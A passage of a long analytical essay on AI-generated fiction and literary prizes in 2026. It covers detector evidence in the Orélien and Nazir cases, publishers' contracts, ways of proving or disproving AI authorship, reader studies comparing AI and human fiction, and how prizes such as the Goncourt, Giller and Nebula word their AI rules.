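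Thomas concludes that either Orélien's style changed suddenly in about 2023 or "a different voice has intruded". The dates don't support a sudden change, because the last of the older texts is from 2017 and Boréal received the novel in 2025, which gave Orélien eight years to change gradually. The older texts are also short pieces for newspapers and websites, which differ from a long novel that editors have worked on. Haitian fiction from before 2022 would be a better control. Boréal and Grasset have both published the Port-au-Prince-born novelist Dany Laferrière and could have run a few hundred pages of his novels through Pangram in an afternoon.

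Even without that control, the results are substantial evidence that a language model worded much of the published text. They don't show where the story came from. An author who pasted a finished draft into a chatbot, chapter by chapter, and asked for more polished French could well get the same result as one who asked for a whole novel. If the detector is right, Orélien could still have finished a draft in 2019, as he claims, but his statement of 13 October that no sentence of the book came from a machine must be false. Bossa dates Orélien's admission that he used AI for research to 21 October, the day Boréal dropped him.

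### Jamir Nazir's drafts

The Commonwealth Foundation faced a similar accusation a few months earlier and decided to ignore detectors. Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, won the Caribbean regional award of its 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize in May with "The Serpent in the Grove". The British literary magazine Granta published the story along with the other regional winners. Readers soon claimed on social media that AI had written it, citing features of its style and sharing detector results. Dancey-Downs quotes one of the lines that puzzled people: "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men".

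The foundation reviewed all five regional winners, including Nazir, and asked them for drafts, timestamped documents, notes and outlines. Its director general, Razmi Farooq, said that detectors give inconsistent results and that the foundation preferred to look at how the work had developed, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), which reproduces a report from The Daily Star in Bangladesh. The foundation was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) also reports. At the start of July it named him the overall winner from 7,806 entries. Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called the story original, poetic and deeply moving.

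Nazir said that the story drew on memories of his childhood and that he had written six or seven drafts, often dictating to his phone. He said he had refined each line before going on because the screen showed only a few at a time. This account is useful because someone can check it. Working that way should leave many small, dated changes, whereas pasting in a chatbot's story leaves one large one.

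Farooq's objection to detectors is fair for the market as a whole, where some are excellent and others flag half of all human fiction. It is also a good reason not to screen every entry. If people had written all 7,806 stories, a detector with a 2 per cent false positive rate would wrongly flag about 156 of them. But the foundation had only five stories to check. It could have used one of the better detectors to choose where to look most closely, and still based its decision on the drafts.

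Granta ended its long partnership with the prize during the controversy. Dancey-Downs reports that it has also decided not to enter publishing partnerships in which it has no editorial control. That policy makes sense whether or not Nazir used AI, because Granta had put its name to a story that other people had chosen and then had to answer for it.

The main decisions of 2026 rested on quite different evidence:

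| Institution | Work | Main evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hachette (March) | *Shy Girl* | Detector result | Withdrew the book |
| Commonwealth Foundation (July) | "The Serpent in the Grove" | Drafts, dated files, notes, outlines | Cleared the author and gave him the overall prize |
| Académie Goncourt (September) | *C'était ça ou mourir* | Conclusions of researchers and journalists; earlier plagiarism | Removed the book from its list |
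| Boréal (October) | *C'était ça ou mourir* | Outside analysis of working versions; metadata | Dropped the author |

The academy settled for a probability, whereas the foundation wanted to see how the story was written. The foundation's method is fairer to an honest writer who keeps drafts, but hard on one who saves over the same file every evening and so has nothing to show. Orélien's decision to stop collecting evidence, which Glorieux reported in October, therefore counts against him somewhat, but it would be wrong to treat missing drafts as a confession.

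### Withdrawn books and contracts

Hachette's withdrawal of Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl* shows a different limit of detectors. If a freelance editor did add the AI text, as Ballard said, Pangram correctly detected it, but the public was wrong to attribute it to her. A detector can't identify who used the model, and several people work on a novel before it is published.

Hachette's response is also hard to reconcile with Grasset's decision in September to stand by Orélien. Grasset belongs to the same group, and Pangram had classed Orélien's novel as almost entirely AI-generated and Ballard's as only partly so. Grasset may have had good reasons for its decision, such as conversations with Orélien about the text.

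In most publishing contracts, the author gives the publisher a warranty, an enforceable promise that typically says the work is original and nobody else owns rights in it. If the promise is false, the publisher can usually cancel the contract and ask for the advance back. French law also requires authors to guarantee the publisher undisturbed and normally exclusive use of the rights. An author whose prose came from a model may have no exclusive rights to sell. In the United States, the Authors Guild advises its members to tell their publishers about AI-generated text, because including it could breach the promise of originality.

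No contract clause is known to have influenced the decisions about Ballard and Orélien. The part of Boréal's statement quoted in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) refers to Orélien's assurances but not to a contract.

The wording of a clause determines what a publisher has to prove. If the author promised to have used no AI at all, traces of AI in a single working file might be enough to prove a breach, and Boréal would not need to know how much of the novel a model had written. But a novelist who asked ChatGPT about bus routes in Panama would also be in breach, and so might one whose word processor suggests corrections. A promise that no AI-generated sentences remain in the final text would be fairer to authors but much harder to enforce, because the publisher couldn't prove a breach from metadata alone. The choice between the two clauses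 can be worth a lot of money when the publisher has paid a large advance.

Ballard's explanation raises a further problem, because under a warranty the author is normally responsible even for text that somebody else inserted. Publishers could deal with this by requiring freelance editors to sign the same warranty, and by keeping the manuscript as the author delivered it, so that anyone can see which passages were added later.

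### Proving that a machine did write it

Entrants to the Prix Pascal have the opposite problem, since they have to show that they did use AI. Their prompts alone can't prove it, because an entrant could write the novel herself and then invent prompts that might have produced it. The jury could not detect this by running the prompts, because a chatbot gives a different text each time.

Someone may well enter a novel written without AI for the Prix Pascal, perhaps because they dislike the prize. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, an international photography competition. The jury gave it third place and the public voted it the winner of the category. Astray then revealed that the photograph was real, and the organisers disqualified it.

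A detector would not be a reliable way for the jury to identify entrants who wrote their novels without AI. If Pangram catches 71 per cent of AI-written French prose, then of 100 entrants who submitted unedited AI text, 29 would wrongly appear to have written without it. So would an entrant who rewrote most of the model's text, as the rules allow.

Complete chat records would be better evidence than a list of prompts. Chatbot services let users export their conversations, including the model's replies. A simple program could compare those replies with the manuscript and count how many sentences the model supplied, how many the author altered and how many appear in no reply. Because users can edit an exported file, the jury should also ask the ten finalists to open the original conversations on the chatbot company's site during a video call, which would take perhaps an hour per finalist.

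An entrant who used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could offer something close to proof. Such a model's output depends partly on random numbers that a program generates from a starting value. If she records that value along with the exact model, the settings and the prompt, the jury can rerun the model and should get the same text, apart from small discrepancies between computers. This is possible with some of Mistral's models but not with ChatGPT or Claude, because their makers keep the models on their own machines and replace them regularly.

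Some developers also watermark the text itself. Google DeepMind described its version, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. The program uses a secret key to slightly favour certain words whenever several would do about equally well. Readers won't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it over a few hundred words. A watermark could confirm an honest entrant's declaration. It would be less useful against a novelist who hides AI prose, because she could remove the watermark by rewriting thoroughly or choose a model that doesn't add one.

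An author who wants to prove that she wrote a book herself can rely mostly on its version history. Online word processors such as Google Docs save dated earlier versions of a document. The history of a novel that the author wrote herself normally shows thousands of small changes over months, including scenes cut and chapters moved. A pasted chapter appears as, for example, 3,000 words added in one minute.

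A file's edit history is not hard to fake. At 40 words a minute, a person can retype a 50,000-word AI novel in about 21 hours, and the file will show steady typing throughout. Real drafts are messier, so an investigator should look for abandoned ideas and for changes in one chapter that force changes in another. A patient cheat could also ask the model for false starts, but keeping dozens of versions consistent with one another and with what she tells interviewers would at some point be more work than writing the book.

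Copies that other people hold are more convincing, because the author can't alter them. If an author emails a draft to a friend, the friend's account also has a dated copy. French authors can also deposit a manuscript with the Société des gens de lettres, or pay the national patent office a small fee to record a dated copy. If Orélien had deposited his draft in 2019, anyone could have compared it with the published novel and seen how much of the wording was already there. For a novel begun today, a single deposit proves only that the text existed on a certain date. An author who wants protection would need to deposit drafts as she writes, perhaps every month.

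## Whether AI can write fiction worth a prize

Even if every entrant to the Prix Pascal is honest about how they worked, the jury still has to decide whether the books are good. Since ChatGPT appeared, researchers have tested AI fiction on readers many times, usually by showing them human and AI texts without saying which was which. Most of these tests used texts of a page or less. The results depend heavily on who the readers are and how the researchers prepared the model.

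### Imitating a known author

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared trained writers with language models in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, among them Annie Ernaux, Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same brief, which contained twenty samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared pairs of passages.

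For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, producing a separate model for each. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage in each round.

| Model and question | MFA readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted: which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
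| Fine-tuned: which is better written? | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned: which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |

The figures for the prompted models follow from the paper's odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, the ratio is (*p*/(1 − *p*))², so a ratio of 0.13 gives a *p* of about 0.27. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that experts preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and the AI writing in 62 per cent afterwards. Those figures are more lopsided, probably because they count the majority verdict of three experts on each pair.

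Fine-tuning made such a difference because it alters the numerical settings behind the model's writing habits. Samples in a prompt only give the model more text to continue, so the habits it acquired in training still shape every sentence. The researchers cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the original passage. After enough of this training, the model's most likely next word is closer to the one Atwood would use than to the one a helpful assistant would use.

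The detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the MFA readers tended to dislike passages with high detector scores. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of this link, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. Clichés therefore leave most of these readers' dislike of the prompted passages unexplained.

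The experiment is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The human writers were also imitating other authors, and most were still graduate students, so outperforming them at imitating Ernaux doesn't show that a model can write as well as Ernaux. The fine-tuned models produced just 30 passages, one per author. The three models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the poor scores for plain prompting are out of date. But nobody is known to have repeated the comparison with expert readers and the models of late 2026.

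Fine-tuning is cheap enough for any entrant to try. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of training a model and generating text at $81 per author, compared with the $25,000 their MFA writers would earn for a 100,000-word manuscript. The $81 excludes the human work of turning raw output into a book. An entrant could fine-tune a model on Proust, who is out of copyright, without needing a living author's consent for that step.

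### Expert readers and everyone else

Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected the judges' reasons and found that general readers mostly praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow, while the experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. General readers also hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, against 0.41 for the MFA readers. Because general readers disagreed so much, their 57 per cent majority is a poor guide to what any one of them would enjoy.

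Larger tests of the public have had similar results. In March 2026 The New York Times published a quiz asking readers to choose between AI and human passages. More than 86,000 people took part and 54 per cent preferred the AI text, according to a later version of the paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude selected the human passages it was compared with, because the newspaper had asked it to pick a strong piece of human writing and then write its own version. On its results page the newspaper gave a sentence from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, "As well ask men what they think of stone", as an example of clunky human writing. The post *hot take problems with ai prose*, on the forum LessWrong, calls it perhaps the strongest sentence in the quiz.

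Complete short stories by AI have done no worse than passages. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,682 adults to rate short stories by people or by ChatGPT. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for how engaging they were. The study used only six stories, so one weak human story could account for much of the difference. The abstract of *Bot or not* describes related experiments in which 905 people read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Those who said they knew AI well did better, but those who said they knew literature well did not.

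The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a similar test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, some by award-winning authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that his readers also preferred the AI stories and could not reliably identify them.

Older models did less well. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 students and to ChatGPT, and 380 readers found the two sets of stories equally novel and entertaining but the AI stories less absorbing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which creative-writing professors, literary agents and other experts assessed 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The AI stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests of creativity as the *New Yorker* stories, according to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments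 in Literary Studies* (2026). Both results are still often quoted, although the models are several generations old.

The writers, critics and other professionals promised for the Prix Pascal's jury will probably judge prose more as the MFA group did than as the public did. They may well be harder to please with ordinary prompted prose than the 86,000 quiz-takers were, but their expertise doesn't guarantee this. If a model wrote much of the prose in *C'était ça ou mourir*, as the detector results suggest, the professional writers of the Académie Goncourt liked that prose enough to put the book on their first selection.

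All these tests used English. Nobody is known to have published a blind comparison of French fiction by people and by current models.

### From a page to a novel

The most obvious gap in this evidence is the lack of longer passages. FlowingData (2026), a site about statistics, noted that the passages in the newspaper quiz were too short to need sustained coherence, and guessed that human writers would do better at longer ones for now.

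A 450-word passage needs a voice, a few good images and a stopping place, but a novel also has to stay consistent from beginning to end. If the old fisherman in the engineer's village novel sells his boat in chapter three, he can't sail it in chapter twenty. Suppose a model contradicts something in the story once every 5,000 words. About one 450-word passage in eleven would contain a contradiction, and few readers would notice it without the earlier pages. A 50,000-word novel would contain ten, and a juror would notice several. The real rate probably rises as the book goes on, because there are more facts to contradict.

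Repetition gets worse in the same way. A character who lets out a long breath before answering is unremarkable once but ridiculous the fortieth time, and a model that favours likely phrases will tend to repeat the gesture. Voice can also drift, because the model continues from all the text so far. After ten chapters the model has written most of that text itself, so a few sample pages at the start may influence it less and less.

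Giving a model room for the whole book does not by itself solve this. *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of consistency errors in AI fiction, cites work from 2024 in which coherence fell as texts grew longer and models struggled at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. A French novel of the length the Prix Pascal asks for is about 75,000 tokens. The models in the 2024 work ran largely unaided, and agent-based systems have since gone well past that length.

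Such systems plan, draft and revise, and they also keep a record of the story so far, which they update after each chapter. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes an agent that keeps separate entries for characters, past events and plot points still to be resolved, such as the outcome of a vote announced in chapter two. The researchers counted errors in a final section of fixed length so that they could compare books of different lengths fairly. The agent's quality and consistency stayed stable between 10,000 and 100,000 words, and its advantage over a system that kept ordinary notes grew with length. This is good evidence that a model can now finish a book without losing track of the story, though readers expect more from a novel than consistency.

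*From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach with Magnet, a system in which each character is an agent with its own personality and proposes what to do next. A critic module refines the proposals, and the system keeps a shared record of the story. On stories of 20 and 100 pages, Magnet needed fewer corrections and scored higher than a single model or two earlier systems. The engineer in Dakar, whose agents are twelve quarrelling villagers, should read this paper before she fills in her technical file. Her agents differ in knowledge as well as personality, but a juror who had read about Magnet in July might not think her method new.

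Language models did the scoring in that study, and they are unreliable judges of fiction. *StoryAlign* (2026) tested the automatic scorers that developers use in training and found that they tend to prefer AI stories to human ones. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared three ways of producing long fiction and had people score the stories. They gave a system with a structured memory of the story's world 84.5 out of 100, against about 80 for each of the other two. An automatic judge scored the same stories nearly six points higher on average and agreed least with the human readers about style and creativity. The test covered only 15 stories, and the human readers differed from one another by 7.5 points on plot and 9 on style, so the four-point lead is weak evidence that the system with structured memory is better.

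Hardly anyone has asked people to read whole AI novels and compare them with human ones. Even in *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a collection of AI-generated books in several languages, two volunteers each read only five sampled passages per book. The closest thing to a long blind reading is a translation study, *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), in which 15 avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word extracts, some from French. They preferred the human translations but struggled to tell which was which. A model translating a text is given the plot and characters, so writing an original novel should be harder. But 15 readers is a small sample, and a preference between translations may not carry over to original fiction.

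Sales are a cruder test of complete books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) sorted books by how much AI text a detector found in them. Those with more than 25 per cent made up 20 per cent of titles but 12.1 per cent of sales, while those with none made up 62.9 per cent of titles and 71.7 per cent of sales. On average, a book in the first group sold a little over half as many copies as one with no detected AI text. Readers may have liked these books less, or people who produce books quickly may spend less time promoting them and have fewer loyal fans. Still, books with more than 25 per cent AI text made up a tenth of the best-selling 5 per cent, so some clearly satisfied paying readers.

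### Better stories that resemble one another

In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories, and some of them could ask GPT-4 for ideas. Readers rated the stories by writers who could get up to five ideas about 8 per cent more novel than those written without AI. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more alike, a fault that a jury reading a hundred manuscripts may notice and a reader of a single book would not.

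This is an early result, since the stories were only eight sentences long and came from one old model, but later work with longer stories and newer models supports it. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, summarised in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, measured how often plot elements recur when a model writes repeatedly from the same starting point. The AI stories often shared plot elements, whereas people rarely came up with the same plot twice. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) notes that models from different companies also independently reuse the same storytelling moves. It traces part of the problem to post-training, the later stage of training with sample answers and ratings, which narrows the range of themes, emotions and styles in the model's fiction. This makes sense, because the answers that most raters like are seldom unusual.

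*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. For each of 10,272 published short stories, a model worked out a prompt that might have led to it. Five models that were recent at the time, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from those prompts. With the originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words. Another model answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the narrator explains the theme.

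Even without any questions about style, a program could separate human from AI stories, scoring 93.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. It did about as well after the researchers had edited the prose. The AI stories explained their themes too much and kept to one tidy plot line. In the human stories, the main characters' choices were more often morally ambiguous and the chronology was more broken up. Each model also had its own habits. Claude's plots barely escalated, and GPT often used gossip to move the story along. But the five models' stories resembled one another much more than the human stories did.

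The human stories came from anthologies, so editors had already rejected the dull ones, but nobody selected the AI stories or asked for revisions. A director who knew about these habits could ask for a story told out of order, with a narrator who explains nothing. This would help her, at least until other entrants gave their models the same instructions.

Researchers don't yet know how much a person's direction restores variety. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) observes that most research has studied people who write with some help from AI. The Prix Pascal invites the reverse, with the AI doing most of the writing and a person stepping in at certain points. If the contest runs for several years and entrants keep their drafts, its entries would be useful for studying this question.

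### When readers know

Every juror of the Prix Pascal will know that a model helped to write every entry, whereas the favourable results depend on readers not knowing whether an AI was involved. Early studies suggested that this knowledge would count heavily against the books. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that readers were less absorbed in a story set in the present if they were told that an AI had written it, but the label made no difference for science fiction. In a study by Haoran Chu and a colleague, people rated stories poorly if they believed that an AI had written them, whether or not it had (University of Florida, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, 2024). Sears and Weisberg (2026) likewise found that readers rated a story higher when they thought a person had written it.

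Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured the effect of authorship labels using a book by Queneau, the co-founder of Oulipo. His *Exercices de style* (1947) tells an anecdote about a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. The researchers chose 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in each style. They asked 556 people whether Queneau's version or GPT-4's better matched the style. Without labels, people chose the AI version 55.3 per cent of the time. With correct labels the figure fell to 47.8 per cent, and with the labels swapped it rose to 61.5 per cent. Labelling the AI version as human rather than AI therefore raised its share by 13.7 percentage points. Some of that may be due to Queneau's name, which appeared on the human label. Thirteen language models did the same task and showed a larger bias against text labelled as AI,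 with a gap of 34.3 points.

A newer experiment, Todasco and Cesare's *Know Your Author* (2026), found almost no penalty for labelling a story as AI-written. In it, 254 Americans read a story of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some were told that the author was J. Taylor, an American writer, some that it was Claude, and the rest saw no author's name. Their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7 were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively. These differences could be due to chance, but the study had too few readers to rule out a modest penalty. Its readers saw a single story, whereas Haverals and Martin's saw two labels side by side and could react to the contrast, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

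The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. They guessed J. Taylor had spent about 148 minutes on it and Claude about six. Among those who believed Claude wrote it, the ones who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more. This could mean that people value effort, or that those who liked the story assumed it had taken longer.

Readers may also mind AI fiction less than they say. *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025) describes an experiment in which readers said they preferred human writing but spent as much time and money on a story labeled as AI-written as on one labeled as human-written.

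The AI label should matter less for the Prix Pascal than these studies might suggest, because every entry carries it. The bigger risk is that jurors will be swayed by effort. If the technical files show that one entrant wrote 400 prompts over two years and another wrote six in an afternoon, the first book may seem better than it is. The organisers could prevent this by having jurors mark the manuscripts before opening the files, which they would still need to judge the novelty of the method. Jurors' opinions of AI will matter too. In the experiment by Todasco and Cesare, people who liked AI were much more willing to recommend the story under Claude's name. People who dislike AI are unlikely to join this jury.

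### A form that nobody expected

None of these experiments tested for the unexpected form that the manifesto demands. Some of the best results for AI came from the opposite approach, in which fine-tuned models won over the MFA readers by imitating an existing author as closely as possible. A novel that imitated Ernaux flawlessly would please many readers, but by the manifesto's standard it should not win the prize.

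Popular taste would not help the jury find an unexpected form either. General readers in these studies preferred prose that was easy to follow, and a new form is usually hard to follow at first. *StoryScope* is closer to what the jury needs because it scores how rare a story's combination of features is. On average, the human stories ranked at the 71st percentile for rarity and the AI stories at the 49th. But its questions come from comparing existing stories, so it can only detect unusual combinations of familiar choices. It would hardly have registered Saporta's loose sheets in 1962, because nobody would have thought to ask whether the pages had an order.

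The Queneau experiment is the best guide to how an entrant might meet the demand. GPT-4, now badly out of date, needed only the plain anecdote and a one-line instruction to produce versions that readers found at least as faithful to the style as the originals in translation. The idea of telling a dull story 99 times and the list of styles both came from Queneau. An entrant with an equally good idea could probably get a current model to write each short exercise well. If her idea needed a single voice sustained for 50,000 words, she would be relying on an ability that nobody has yet tested on readers.

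## Where help ends and authorship begins

Philippe Jaenada won the Goncourt on 3 November 2026 with *L'Inconnue du quai de Javel* ("The unknown woman of the Quai de Javel"). He said that ten of the novel's words came from ChatGPT. The book is the best-known example of allowing authors to use a little AI if they declare it, a position between banning AI and awarding a prize for its use. Few people would disqualify a long novel over ten words. It is harder to write a rule that accepts such a novel but excludes one mostly written by a model, and harder still to say who owns the books in between.

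### Ten words on page 215

The novel reopens the unsolved murder of Louise Cansot, a 29-year-old Breton who worked as a model in Paris and died beside the Seine in September 1949. Jaenada narrates his investigation in the first person, searching archives and visiting the places she knew, with many jokes and digressions. *Philippe Jaenada dévoile les trois usages de ChatGPT dans son Goncourt* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that he told the radio station France Inter on the morning after the award that he had used ChatGPT three times, once to "play with" his readers.

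He gave the details two days later, in a statement to AFP that Blick's *Polémique au Goncourt* (2026) quotes. For the first use, he asked two chatbots whether a young woman's long dark hair or the paving stones of Paris would dry faster on a 17-degree night with little wind. Their answers were absurdly precise and contradicted each other, and he made fun of the tool for it. The second use was ordinary research into whether a corpse's fingers wrinkle in hot water as living ones do. For the third, he hid in the text half a sentence that the AI had written.

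He revealed the half-sentence that evening on the radio station RTL. The full sentence says that believing "doesn't eat any bread", a French idiom for something that costs nothing, "mais ça n'en met pas non plus sur la table" (but it doesn't put any on the table either). The second half has ten words, the number he had given, so it is presumably ChatGPT's part. The headline of RTL's *Si tu veux je t'invente un cliché* (2026), "If you like, I'll invent a cliché for you", describes the result fairly.

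Blick reports that the novel mentions his use of AI. Readers had sent him dozens of guesses about the hidden sentence since the book came out in August, all wrong. They probably would not have looked for it unless he had told them it was there. The detector Pangram, which someone ran on all eight novels on the academy's October list, could not have helped them, because a ten-word sentence is far too short to classify.

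In the same statement, Jaenada called it "ridiculously absurd" to think that he had used generative AI to write anything in the book. Taken literally, this is false, because ten words, which he planted as a joke, came from AI. He evidently doesn't count the joke as writing, and many authors would agree. He might therefore have answered no to a form asking "Did you use AI to write this book?", even though he was the one finalist who was open about using it. His account also rests entirely on his own word, since nobody is known to have examined his files.

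### The charge of a double standard

People on social media asked why the academy had dropped Thélyson Orélien on suspicion of using AI, then honoured an author who admitted using it. The academy's chair, Philippe Claudel, had defended the decision to drop Orélien two weeks before the award. RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) quotes him as saying that everything pointed the same way, whichever detector one used. AFP had reported in September that detectors gave different results, so he was probably overstating their agreement.

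The academy suspected that a model had written most of Orélien's novel, and it also had his plagiarism to consider. But Jaenada used only ten words from AI, and he told his readers that he was playing with it.

Still, the academy handled Jaenada's admission untidily. On 3 November, the day the jurors gave him the prize by six votes to three over Sylvain Prudhomme, he told them which sentence it was. Schwartz points out that Jaenada has not made clear whether he told them before or after the vote. The academy could easily have asked all four finalists in October.

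The academy's September statement against AI was also too broad to be consistent with its own choice of winner, and the academy seems to have recognized this. Delorme (2026) reports in *Pourquoi le Prix Goncourt veut désormais garantir une plume humaine* that the academy is considering a rule that only a work written by a human being can win. Jaenada's novel would pass that test in any ordinary sense of "written", but so might books made with much more AI.

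### Rie Kudan's five per cent

In January 2024, Japan's Akutagawa Prize had gone to a novel with more generated text, Rie Kudan's *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. It follows an architect designing a comfortable high-rise prison in a city where people constantly consult a chatbot. Foreign headlines made Kudan's remark that 5 per cent of the book came from ChatGPT sound like a confession. She later explained that the generated text was in the chatbot's replies to the architect. One of the judges, the novelist Keiichiro Hirano, wrote on X that the committee did not see a problem with it.

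In a novel of 50,000 words, 5 per cent would be 2,500 words, 250 times as many as Jaenada took from ChatGPT, but the justification is much the same. Kudan's reader knows that a machine is speaking, and its smooth, evasive politeness is part of what the novel is about. If she had used 2,500 machine-written words for the last chapter without saying so, the percentage would be the same, but most readers would feel cheated. A rule that sets only a maximum percentage would treat both versions alike.

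Kudan later reversed the proportions in a short story that a magazine published in 2025. ChatGPT wrote about 95 per cent of the text and she wrote the rest. She disclosed this, so readers had no grounds to complain that they had been misled.

### What the established prizes forbid

By October 2026, the organisers of established prizes were rewriting their rules to exclude AI-generated books, AFP reported in The Straits Times. The rules differ considerably in what they forbid, and hardly any include a way to check compliance.

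| Prize | What it forbids | What authors must declare | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goncourt | Opposes texts generated "with the assistance of AI"; considering a rule that requires a human author | Nothing known | The academy, when a case arises |
| Fnac | No AI rule known | Nothing known | Nobody known |
| Giller and Writers' Trust (Canada) | Works written by AI | Nothing known | Largely the publishers |
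| Governor General's awards (Canada) | Policy being drafted | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| Luxembourg's national contest | Any recourse to AI | Signed declaration that the author used none | No check known |
| Nebula (United States) | Works written wholly or partly with a language model | Any use of one | Relies on the author's word |

The Canadian prizes leave the checking to publishers because publishers work closely with their authors. Elana Rabinovitch, who runs the Giller, says this makes them better placed than a prize to know whether a writer used AI (La Presse Canadienne, *Les éditeurs les mieux placés pour repérer l'IA*, 2026). The Booker Prize also takes its entries from publishers, so it depends on them in much the same way. Rabinovitch is right that an editor who has read several drafts knows more than a juror who has read only the finished book. But Boréal worked on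 Orélien's novel and still needed outside analysts to find the traces of AI. A publisher also makes money when its book wins, which gives it a reason not to check too closely beforehand.

The *Déclaration sur l'honneur* from Luxembourg's ministère de la Culture requires entrants to the 2026 contest to swear themselves that they produced the typescript "sans recours à l'intelligence artificielle" (without recourse to AI). But the only use of AI it lists as a violation is submitting a text that an AI tool generated. A novelist who asked ChatGPT about tram routes would therefore break the oath without committing the listed violation. The form is more precise about copying, since it also forbids entrants to pass off translations of existing works, even partial ones, as their own. That rule would have covered the newspaper column that Orélien adapted in 2013.

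The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, which gives the Nebula awards, briefly tried the middle position in December 2025. Its new rules excluded works written entirely by a language model and required other nominees to disclose any use of one, so that voters could decide for themselves. Many members were outraged. Within days the association apologised and excluded works written even partly with a language model. Nominees must still disclose any use, but doing so now disqualifies them. A writer who asked a chatbot to tidy one paragraph can therefore stay eligible only by hiding it.

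Under a strict rule, authors can also be disqualified for other people's choices. In November 2025 the organisers of New Zealand's Ockham book awards ruled out books by Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither because the covers contained AI-generated images, although neither author had used AI in her writing. The publisher said the organisers had changed the guidelines in August, after it had finished the covers.

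### Four ways of using AI

Suppose four novelists enter their books for all these prizes. The first used a chatbot for research, the second had one correct her French, and the third kept one passage that a chatbot wrote. The fourth is the engineer in Dakar, whose agents wrote all the prose under her close direction. The table shows how each would fare under the rules as the press or the organisers have worded them.

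| Rule | Research | Correction | One passage | Whole text, directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goncourt, September statement | Unclear | Unclear | Barred | Barred |
| Goncourt, rule under consideration | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Probably barred |
| Giller and Writers' Trust | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear | Barred |
| Luxembourg, declaration | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
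| Nebula | Probably barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Prix Pascal | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A ban on using AI for research is the hardest to defend. A novelist who wants to know how fingers wrinkle could ask a doctor, read a textbook or use a search engine, many of which now show an AI-written answer above the links. Nobody would credit the doctor as an author of the novel for answering. If Orélien used AI only for research, as he says, his book should have been eligible for any prize that honours writing, though he should still have told Boréal.

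Correction can gradually become rewriting. Suppose the second novelist writes, "The old man looked at the sea, it was rising since his childhood." A chatbot asked to correct this might return, "The old man looked at the sea. It had been rising since his childhood." The grammar is better and the sentence is still hers. Asked to make it more elegant, the chatbot might offer, "The old man watched the sea that had been climbing towards him all his life." This version contains an image she didn't think of. If she accepts a change like that in every paragraph, a model has worded much of the book, although she can truthfully say that she wrote a full draft and only had it corrected.

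Kudan's novel shows that a single passage's place in the book matters more than its length. The fourth case depends on what "written" means. By the Prix Pascal's standard, the engineer is the author because she conceived and directed the book. The Goncourt academy would presumably say that she did not write the novel because she did not choose its words. The academy should say so in its new rule. If "written by a human being" means that a person composed the sentences, the rule excludes her book and admits Jaenada's for a reason everyone can see.

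### What a declaration should ask

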